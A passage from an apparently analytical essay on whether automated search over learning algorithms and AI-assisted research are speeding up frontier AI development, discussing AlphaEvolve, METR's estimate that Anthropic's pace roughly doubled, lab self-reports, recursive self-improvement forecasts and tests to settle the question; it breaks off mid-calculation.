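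*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests whether evolution is needed at all. It compares elaborate search systems with much simpler methods, such as asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best. The simple methods matched or beat the elaborate ones in all three areas tested, which were mathematical bounds of the kind AlphaEvolve works on, scaffold design, and machine-learning competitions. Random choice had done similarly well in Li and Talwalkar's test of architecture search. On the mathematical problems, success depended mainly on how an expert had framed the search and what advice the prompt contained. In scaffold design, small and noisy tests led the searches to pick poor designs, and the best scaffold was a hand-written one that runs a model several times and takes the most common answer.

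This conflicts with AlphaEvolve's own test, in which removing the archive hurt performance, and with the results for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The conflict may come partly from the baselines. Without an archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine builds on its latest version even when that version is bad, which makes it a weak baseline. Independent sampling avoids this problem because every attempt starts afresh. The choice of test problems may also matter. An archive should help most when a solution needs many steps that each build on the last, and several popular test problems may need only a few. A fair comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine would spend the same $22,000 on independent rewrites of the starting agent and allow every agent the same number of attempts per task.

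## What frontier laboratories do in practice

Google has published the clearest account of a search that helped train a frontier model. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it listed four uses inside the company. In each, AlphaEvolve rewrote a small piece of code or circuitry that engineers would otherwise have tuned by hand.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Effect that Google reported |
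|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A routine for attention, the transformer's central operation, on graphics processors | 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip | Fewer unnecessary bits |

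The data-centre rule is a short function that scores every machine for each new job. Jobs need both processors and memory, so a machine's idle processors go to waste when it has no free memory. AlphaEvolve tried many versions of the function in a simulator that replays past workloads. Google had also trained a neural network for the same task by reinforcement learning, but preferred AlphaEvolve's function because it worked better and engineers could read it. The function had been running for more than a year when Google announced it.

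The 1% saving is the result most directly relevant to frontier models. A routine that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that the routine previously took about 5% of Gemini's training time. Eliminating the routine entirely would have saved only about 5%.

Making a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP 1% more efficient saves $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 250 times the compute DeepMind used to find the Disco103 learning rule. A laboratory can therefore recover the compute used in a fairly large search from a single training run. But if better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, efficiency improves by another 1% roughly every three days. Without AlphaEvolve's routine, Gemini would have taken slightly longer to train, but it would not have been anywhere near a generation worse.

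AlphaEvolve is a search led by a language model, but in these four cases it did not search over learners. Gemini learns the same things from the same data whether its multiplication routine is fast or slow. This also made the search practical for Google, because timing a routine takes almost no compute compared with training a model. So these successes are weak evidence about searches that have to train every candidate.

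The figures come from Google. Its test of whether evolution helps used two mathematical problems, so Gemini's suggestions might have produced some of the savings without an archive. Still, a rule that runs in Google's data centres has to handle real jobs, which is a harder test than most benchmarks.

### How much of the work AI does

Other laboratories have published more about how much of their research is done by AI than about what they search for. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's main software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

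Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to work out what it does mean. A simple version of such a calculation treats research output as a mixture of code and everything else, such as choosing questions and reading results. If $s$ is the share of coding in the mixture, and the amount of code rises eightfold while the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of

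$$U = 8^{s}$$

If coding is a third of the work, the factor is 2, and if it is half, the factor is 2.8. Kwa concludes that the gain per researcher from coding agents is above 2 in all the standard models he tried. This assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line written before 2025, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs for the same job. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

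In September Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those ratings were slightly more lenient in August than in February, the figures would overstate the increase, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

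OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In the company's own measurements, a person still had to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours.

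OpenAI also reportedly rated a model "High" for AI self-improvement in a November 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with a 2024 baseline. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. If the November rating uses these definitions, it roughly matches what OpenAI had already claimed for its intern, so it adds little independent evidence. In other fields, OpenAI has given High ratings as a precaution when it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

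In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

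Two projects are too few to support a success rate, people who have spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it, and newer models might do better. But the pattern fits what the laboratories themselves report. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Agents can do the engineering, but people still mostly decide what is worth doing.

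### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Figures for code and tasks measure the inputs to research, but METR, an outside group, has tried to measure the results. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

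A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people did the work. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the growth of training computation, headcount, code output, spending on agents and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. Anthropic sometimes withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models.

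The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth per year since October 2025}}{\text{growth per year before October 2025}} \approx 1.9$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year, it would now be gaining 19.

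The ratio depends on the old rate as much as on the new one. With a current gain of 19 points a year, an old rate of 13.6 would give a ratio of 1.4. METR got this ratio when it included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the analyses METR tried. METR's overall judgement allows for this spread, and it would not be surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3.

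The acceleration is clearest in unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves.)

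METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, and says that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less well supported than the 1.9, because nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic without Claude. New data, more staff or a good idea that someone would have had anyway could each explain some of the acceleration.

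Staff report much bigger gains than the company as a whole seems to have made. In informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service, those using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, but the gap is smaller than it looks. Suppose that half of the old pace came from bigger training runs and half from better methods, and that progress on methods rises with the square root of research labour, because experiments need computing as well as people. If everyone at the company were 12 times as productive, the overall pace would become

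$$0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{12} \approx 2.2$$

times the old one. The assumptions are invented, and slightly different ones would give 1.5 or 3. But they show why a doubling takes so much extra labour. METR had expected a marked overall acceleration to be surprising for this sort of reason, since progress depends on growing computation and yields diminishing returns.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how the hidden evidence fits together.

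### Why Anthropic's September answer was different

In September, while METR was still working, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings can differ for several reasons, only some of which involve a real disagreement.

Some of the gap arises because the estimates were made at different times. METR's figure of 1.9 includes newer unreleased models, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this is why it exceeds the 1.7 in Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's September document for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. One of the unreleased models finished training only in September or October, so a September analysis could hardly have included its final scores.

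The word "sustained" also matters. If progress ran at 1.5 times the old rate for six months and then at 2.3 times for another six, it would average 1.9 times over the year, but it would have been more than double the old rate for only half that time. A company looking for a lasting change could fairly say that it hadn't seen one yet.

The largest difference between the two ratios may be what they compare. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its research was not moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR compares the current pace with the pace in 2024 and 2025, whatever caused the change. If the overall pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's share of the increase raises the pace from 1 to 1.8, which is less than a doubling. METR's best guesses are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement.

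That calculation leaves out the help AI was already giving before October 2025. If AI had made research 1.2 times as fast by then, the total speedup over a world without AI would be $1.2 \times 1.8 \approx 2.2$. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and small changes to them can move the answer from one side of 2 to the other.

Anthropic also had a reason to prefer the lower side, because it treats a doubling as a sign that its models are approaching a level of danger that calls for stronger precautions. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 evolution estimate and now works at METR, reads the company's policy and METR's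 findings as meaning that Anthropic has passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The public and private versions of the August report differed in tone. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic used the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and added that it might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the public version understated what was happening.

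McCandlish has since written that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promises a separate analysis from the company. On the published evidence, it is quite likely that Anthropic's pace rose by at least 40%, and about as likely as not that it has doubled. The difference between "just under two" and "about two" is far smaller than the error in either estimate.

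### When agents count as an outer loop

An agent could account for the entire increase in pace by speeding up many ordinary engineering jobs, so the increase does not show that anyone is searching over learners. Whether an agent's work counts as an outer loop over learners depends on the job.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run is unstable. Claude reads the logs, lowers the learning rate and restarts the run. This is automated engineering, with one learner and no comparison. If the engineer asks for the best learning rate and Claude trains twenty small models with different rates, this is an outer loop, but only ordinary tuning. If Claude instead rewrites the optimiser's code, trains a small model with each version, archives the good ones and builds on them for a thousand rounds, a language model is leading a search over learners. All three jobs could appear in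 the same figures as work that Claude did.

| Case | Nearest of the four kinds | Does a search compare learners? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve at Google | Search led by a language model | No, it compares programs that do the same work at different speeds or costs |
| Claude writing over 80% of merged code | Automated AI research, mostly as assistance | Not as such, since most code has nothing to do with choosing between learners |
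| Claude "leading" 26% of research and development | Automated AI research under supervision | Possibly in some projects, but Anthropic's figure does not separate them |
| OpenAI's research intern | Automated AI research under direction | The same uncertainty applies |
| The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test | Automated AI research | No, they tried to answer set questions and people judged the papers |
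| The doubling that METR estimates | None, because it measures a company's pace | METR's public version does not settle it |

No row contains a search from scratch, implicit meta-learning or a documented search over learners.

The best clue about Anthropic comes from the interviews, in which staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions may soon play a larger role. This makes it unlikely that a large automatic search over learners is already driving the company's progress, but it doesn't rule out many small searches. A researcher who asks an agent to try fifty variants of a loss function overnight would probably, and correctly, call this assistance, even though the agent is also running a short outer loop.

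This sort of search matters for the modest claim that search will supply parts of the pipeline. Agents make an outer loop much easier to set up, because they can write the code that launches the runs, collects the scores and proposes the next batch, which somebody used to have to write. But the runs still need as much computing as before. If computing for experiments is the scarce resource, agents would mostly help laboratories choose better experiments, and the number of learners they can compare would grow much more slowly than the amount of code they write.

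### What secrecy and self-reporting do to the evidence

Anthropic's redactions cover what is driving the speed-up. McCandlish defends them by saying that revealing the cause would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The company would redact the cause if it were a search over learners, but also if it were a better data mixture, a cheaper way of running reinforcement learning, or a new architecture that a person thought of.

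Self-reports can overstate or understate how useful AI is, and the best-studied error is overstatement. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

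The tools in that trial were far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the trial is no longer evidence that AI slows programmers down. It is still good evidence that people judge their own speed badly, since these programmers had just finished the tasks and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The Anthropic staff who reported a twelvefold gain were answering a much harder question, about all of their work, and they answered it quickly.

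Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier survey of this kind and asks Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering. It suggests that if Anthropic doesn't think the survey means much, the company could say so or leave such surveys out. METR had similar doubts about the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The review adds that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

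Trials that might settle the matter have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the experiment, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up will tend to be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not time people reliably when they ran several agents at once. It believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the difference.

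The benchmark index may exaggerate progress on the messier work that makes up most jobs, because it covers tasks whose answers a program or another model can check, and laboratories train on similar tasks. But METR says that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, and that some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further.

Anthropic's commercial and political motives are just as mixed. It planned to sell shares to the public in the month that METR's assessment appeared, and investors may like to hear that Claude is speeding up its own development. But its chief executive had asked the industry in September to slow down, which gives the company reason to play down its own acceleration. The August report suggests that caution about the safety threshold had more influence on what Anthropic published, at least that month.

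Secrecy probably leaves the public record on search over learners too thin to show what laboratories do. A company loses little by publishing a faster multiplication routine that depends on its own chips, but publishing a better learning rule would help every competitor. Outsiders therefore don't see the best results, or the failed searches, which also go unpublished.

There is a limit to how large an advantage closed laboratories could be hiding. DeepSeek says that its models, built with a published and largely hand-chosen recipe, match the best closed models on several practical coding tests. If a hidden search had given a closed laboratory a learner a full generation better, DeepSeek should be losing those tests badly. It does trail on expert scientific tasks, which could reflect a hidden advantage of some kind, but more computation and better data would explain the gap just as well.

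## Forecasts, and the observations that would confirm or refute them

Few forecasters discuss search over learners. Most predict when AI will automate research or outperform human experts, and either could happen without an outer loop that compares learners. The forecasts that do address search come mainly from people who have founded companies to pursue it.

### Recursive and Sakana AI

Recursive Superintelligence, which launched in May 2026 with $650 million, has made the most direct forecast on this question. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms" the fastest path to superintelligence. It plans to start with AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences. Its eight co-founders include Clune, who in 2019 expected search to reach general AI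 before hand design did, and Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended. The forecast has no date, and the company had published no concrete technical results when it launched.

GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm and a lead investor in Recursive, describes a system that will find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. GV presents this system as a complement to pretraining, which is closer to the modest claim about search than to the strong claim that search will replace today's pipeline. Four of Recursive's employees worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Clune, so the company will probably start with search led by a language model. GV says the first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", but doesn't explain how to measure that.

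Sakana AI is betting that self-improvement will work with modest computing power and let countries such as Japan build their own advanced AI. It plans to start with models designed for agents, move on to automated research, and then build agents that write and test the code of the models they run on. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* calls this plausible but finds no proof yet that self-improvement can offset the advantage of large data centres.

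Sakana AI's best argument is that its searches need few attempts. But even a short search takes a lot of compute if every candidate needs a full-size training run, so the forecast depends on results from small runs holding for large models.

### What investors' money is worth as evidence

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so an investment is a more serious forecast than a blog post. It is also a biased one, because investors need only a small chance of an enormous payoff. Recursive's investors valued it at $4.65 billion. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion, and we ignore later dilution and the years of waiting, they break even at a probability of

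$$\frac{4.65}{1{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

If the payoff is $100 billion, investors need almost a 5% chance of success. They could therefore have paid this price while thinking the company will probably fail. They may also expect to recover some of their money by selling a team of well-known researchers to a larger company.

Investors have also backed the opposite view. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs on the thesis that language models are the wrong path to human-level AI. According to the personal blog jacobbrooke95 (2026), he raised $1.03 billion, more than 1.5 times as much as Recursive, and expects the self-improvement loop to run into fundamental limits. Sakana AI has raised less. In November 2025, TechCrunch reported a round of about $135 million at a valuation of about $2.65 billion.

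These investors also do not decide independently. The analyst Michael Spencer, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, observed that the latest batch of huge seed rounds went to startups focused on self-improvement. Investors who follow one another into a fashionable field provide much less evidence than investors who reach the same view separately. But the money changes what is likely to happen, because Recursive can now run searches that a university group could not afford.

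### Forecasts that bear on the question indirectly

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton forecast in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will learn mainly from data they generate by acting, and that this data will eventually dwarf the human data used today. The growth of reinforcement learning at the frontier fits this forecast. Silver also co-wrote the DiscoRL paper, on learning rules found by search. But the essay's forecast could come true even if people go on writing the rules, because a single learner can gather experience indefinitely.

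LeCun's own approach is a world model that uses an architecture called JEPA, which predicts abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel. People designed JEPA, so if he is right, one hand-designed learner will replace another.

The same applies to a bet between two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Frankle looks very likely to win. That would count against the strong claim about search, at least over the period of the bet, but hardly against the modest one, because Swish and AlphaEvolve's faster routines were all used in transformers. A win for Rush would be little evidence for search either, because people designed the transformer's main rivals too.

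Surveys of researchers have used even broader questions. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. Clune would agree, but so would LeCun, and so might someone who expects people to invent the missing idea. Laboratories have also changed their methods since then, so it is unclear what "current approaches" would cover today. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Neither survey included a question about search over learners.

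The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its forecasts moved later during 2025, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter.

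The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless laboratories deliberately slow down. A company has one when it would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest reason for the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, from which they infer a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

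Their methods give different dates, from early 2027 to mid-2028:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up by now | February 2027 (median) |

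The February date deserves the least trust. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. Discarding the runs without one by then assumes that the model was right and an unlikely outcome occurred. But the observation is also evidence that the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it failed.

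All of this also depends on an estimate that METR considers uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has risen 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI has sped up the work 1.24-fold. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already expected for this year, according to thezvi.

Other forecasters have changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR's report covers the automation of AI research and gives no evidence that this would lead to AI that beats experts at everything else, which might need data from other fields. He also thinks more computing for experiments has probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the laboratories are gaining the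 computing that a search over learners needs, though they may not use it for that.

An automated researcher could settle the question about search either way. It might search over learners constantly, because it can keep launching experiments without rest, or it might have good enough ideas to need few searches. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models already do well, where great persistence turns up many overlooked results. This is close to a forecast that search led by a language model will work. The comparison is weakest on checking results, because a computer can check most proofs quickly, while checking an idea about frontier training may take a training run.

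### Whether improvement feeds on itself

If every better model made the next improvement easier to find, even a weak search could eventually become a frontier route. Whether the loop is strong enough for that depends on a few numbers. Imagine that a laboratory freezes its staff and its computers. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, that model does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that progress accelerates without outside help when

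$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times k > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises when training needs less computation to reach the same ability, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. The ratio $g_A/g_R$ measures how much progress a given increase in effort produces. The term $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $k$ converts growth in efficiency into points on that index.

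Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Epoch AI's data put $k$ at about 6.5, so $u$ must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that it has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, which gives

$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.59$$

Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 7 points would roughly triple it, which is what the next tripling of efficiency requires. If each point raises effort by only 9%, effort wouldn't quite double, so the next gain would be smaller and the loop would fade.

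A fading loop can still have a large effect. Suppose new staff make a laboratory's algorithms 10% more efficient. The better models that result add about 6% more, those gains add another 3.5%, and so on, for a total of about 24%. A loop of strength 0.59 therefore more than doubles the effect of other sources of progress, so the doubling METR found at Anthropic could have happened without the loop being self-sustaining.

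In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' figure implies that it needs to be only 1.7 times stronger. Both use essentially the same condition, that each improvement must lead to another at least as large, but Naam sees much heavier diminishing returns at every step. A loop as weak as he estimates would amplify other gains by only 11% to 25%, which is hard to reconcile with METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR could be wrong, or the arrival of coding agents could have given a one-time boost, which the formula leaves out because it describes steady growth.

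Naam's strongest evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research. Without human help, its models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. Benchmarks and extrapolations from them suggest a horizon of several hours. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added that this gap had grown since June and that data from Google also showed performance on real work lagging far behind benchmark performance. But this measures agents working alone, whereas $u$ also includes help to human researchers, so a short horizon doesn't prove that the loop is weak.

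Cunningham and colleagues' result is also fragile. They list an estimate that the laboratories' algorithms combined improve tenfold a year, more than three times the rate they use. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the first term to 2.1 and the product to 1.2, above the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is also growing tenfold a year, the product falls to 0.59. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

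The calculation would change if AI did all the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers this case, in which progress accelerates only if a number, $r$, exceeds 1. This number falls as easy improvements run out and as more researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. It plays much the same role as $g_A/g_R$, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1, so the best available estimate is close to the threshold for acceleration.

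Searches work best where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models run efficiently than with designing architectures. Suppose training has two parts that use equal compute, and search can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute tenfold makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting it a hundredfold raises this only to 1.98. The gain stays below 2 unless the other part also improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A laboratory in the middle of one would see real acceleration and might wrongly expect it to last.

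Time is another limit. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each improvement cycle rapidly approaches zero. A search that had to train each generation of learners for three months could complete only four generations a year. Smaller training runs would shorten the cycle if their results held at full scale.

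### Tests that would separate the views

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* measures progress by whether a changed system does its tasks better, keeps the abilities it already had, and gets better at producing the next change. It compares studies by whether they used independent tests, controlled the resources each method received, tried the result in new settings, and ran for several rounds. It finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

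Three of the tests below follow from those standards. The first and last deal with the size of the effect at the frontier, which the survey's criteria don't cover.

| Test | Result that would favour search as a frontier route | Result that would favour the sceptics | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a frontier model without the components that search found | It falls back by about a generation | The loss is no bigger than the difference between two ordinary runs | Only if a laboratory publishes it |
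| Give simpler methods the same budget | Search wins, and its lead grows with the budget | Random choice or independent attempts keep up | Yes, at small and medium scale |
| Find a learning rule in small models and use it in large ones | Its advantage holds or grows | Its advantage shrinks towards nothing | Partly, through models with open weights |
| Run the search for several generations | Later searchers need fewer trials for the same gain | Gains stop after a generation or two | Yes, for small systems |
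| Measure the share of development computation spent on search | It is large and rises for several years | It stays at a few per cent | No |

Retraining a frontier model is the most direct test and the most expensive. For a fair comparison, the engineers would have to replace each component they remove with the best hand-designed alternative, then retune the rest of the recipe, which they had adjusted to suit the original component. Even then, the effect of one component may be too small to detect. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is worth about 0.06 points on the capabilities index, compared with 7 points for a year's tripling in efficiency. The laboratory should therefore remove all of search's contributions together, since many small effects might add up to a large one.

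A comparison with simpler methods has to include several budgets, because one method may win with 100 trials and another with 10,000. Suppose a language model writes independent candidates whose scores follow a bell curve. The best of 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so a hundred times as much computation adds only 1.4 standard deviations. A search that builds on its earlier successes ought to beat this baseline by a growing margin as trials increase. If it doesn't, its archive of those successes is adding little. Naam reports a similar pattern in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, where agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but add quickly diminishing amounts on harder ones. Published comparisons for code search disagree about whether evolution is needed, and they mostly use one budget.

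Some evidence already supports the sceptics on the test that moves a rule from small models to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which would compound over three years to 3.4-fold and 15.6-fold. If so, a search that scored its candidates in small runs would have missed most of the progress that mattered at the frontier. This is again the danger of a deceptive objective, though these improvements came from people who were aiming at large models.

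A test over several generations needs a standard for what counts as improvement. The standard in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is whether each system helps to build one that is better at improving, meaning one that achieves a similar advance with less effort or a bigger advance with the same resources. These gains have to continue from each system to the next. The paper also notes that improvements can get harder to find even while progress speeds up, which makes simple comparisons misleading. Suppose a searcher needs 1,000 trials to cut training costs by 10%, and its successor needs 1,500 for the next 10%. The successor looks worse, but the easy savings may already have been found. If the original searcher would have needed 2,000 trials from the same starting point, the successor is better. Researchers therefore have to give both searchers the same learner to improve and the same number of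 trials. The experiment is affordable with small learners, and an outside group should run it because a company selling self-improvement has an interest in the result.

The share of computation that a laboratory spends on search is useful because it shows how much the laboratory believes search contributes. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget sensibly, an input's share of the spending, written as a fraction, equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. A laboratory that gives search 5% of its research budget is acting as if doubling search would raise its research output by about 3.5%, while one that gives it 40% thinks search is central.

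The computation for bigger searches may already exist. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A search that used as much computation as all the final runs together would take a ninth of the experimental budget, so the objection that search needs too much computation is weaker than a comparison with a single model suggests. But nobody outside the company knows how much of that experimental work compares learners automatically. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish their spending by type of experiment. For those figures to be useful, laboratories would also have to say whether an engineer's overnight batch of fifty variants counts as search.

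### How much one result should change a forecast

Take the hypothesis $H$ that search over learners will become a frontier route by the end of 2030, and start with a probability of 10%. The evidence $E$ is a published result, which an independent group has repeated, in which a learning rule that search found on models of a billion weights beats equally well-tuned GRPO on a model a hundred times larger. Suppose such a result would appear by the end of 2028 with probability 50% if $H$ is true and 10% if it is false, since search could supply one useful rule without ever becoming a frontier route. All of these numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

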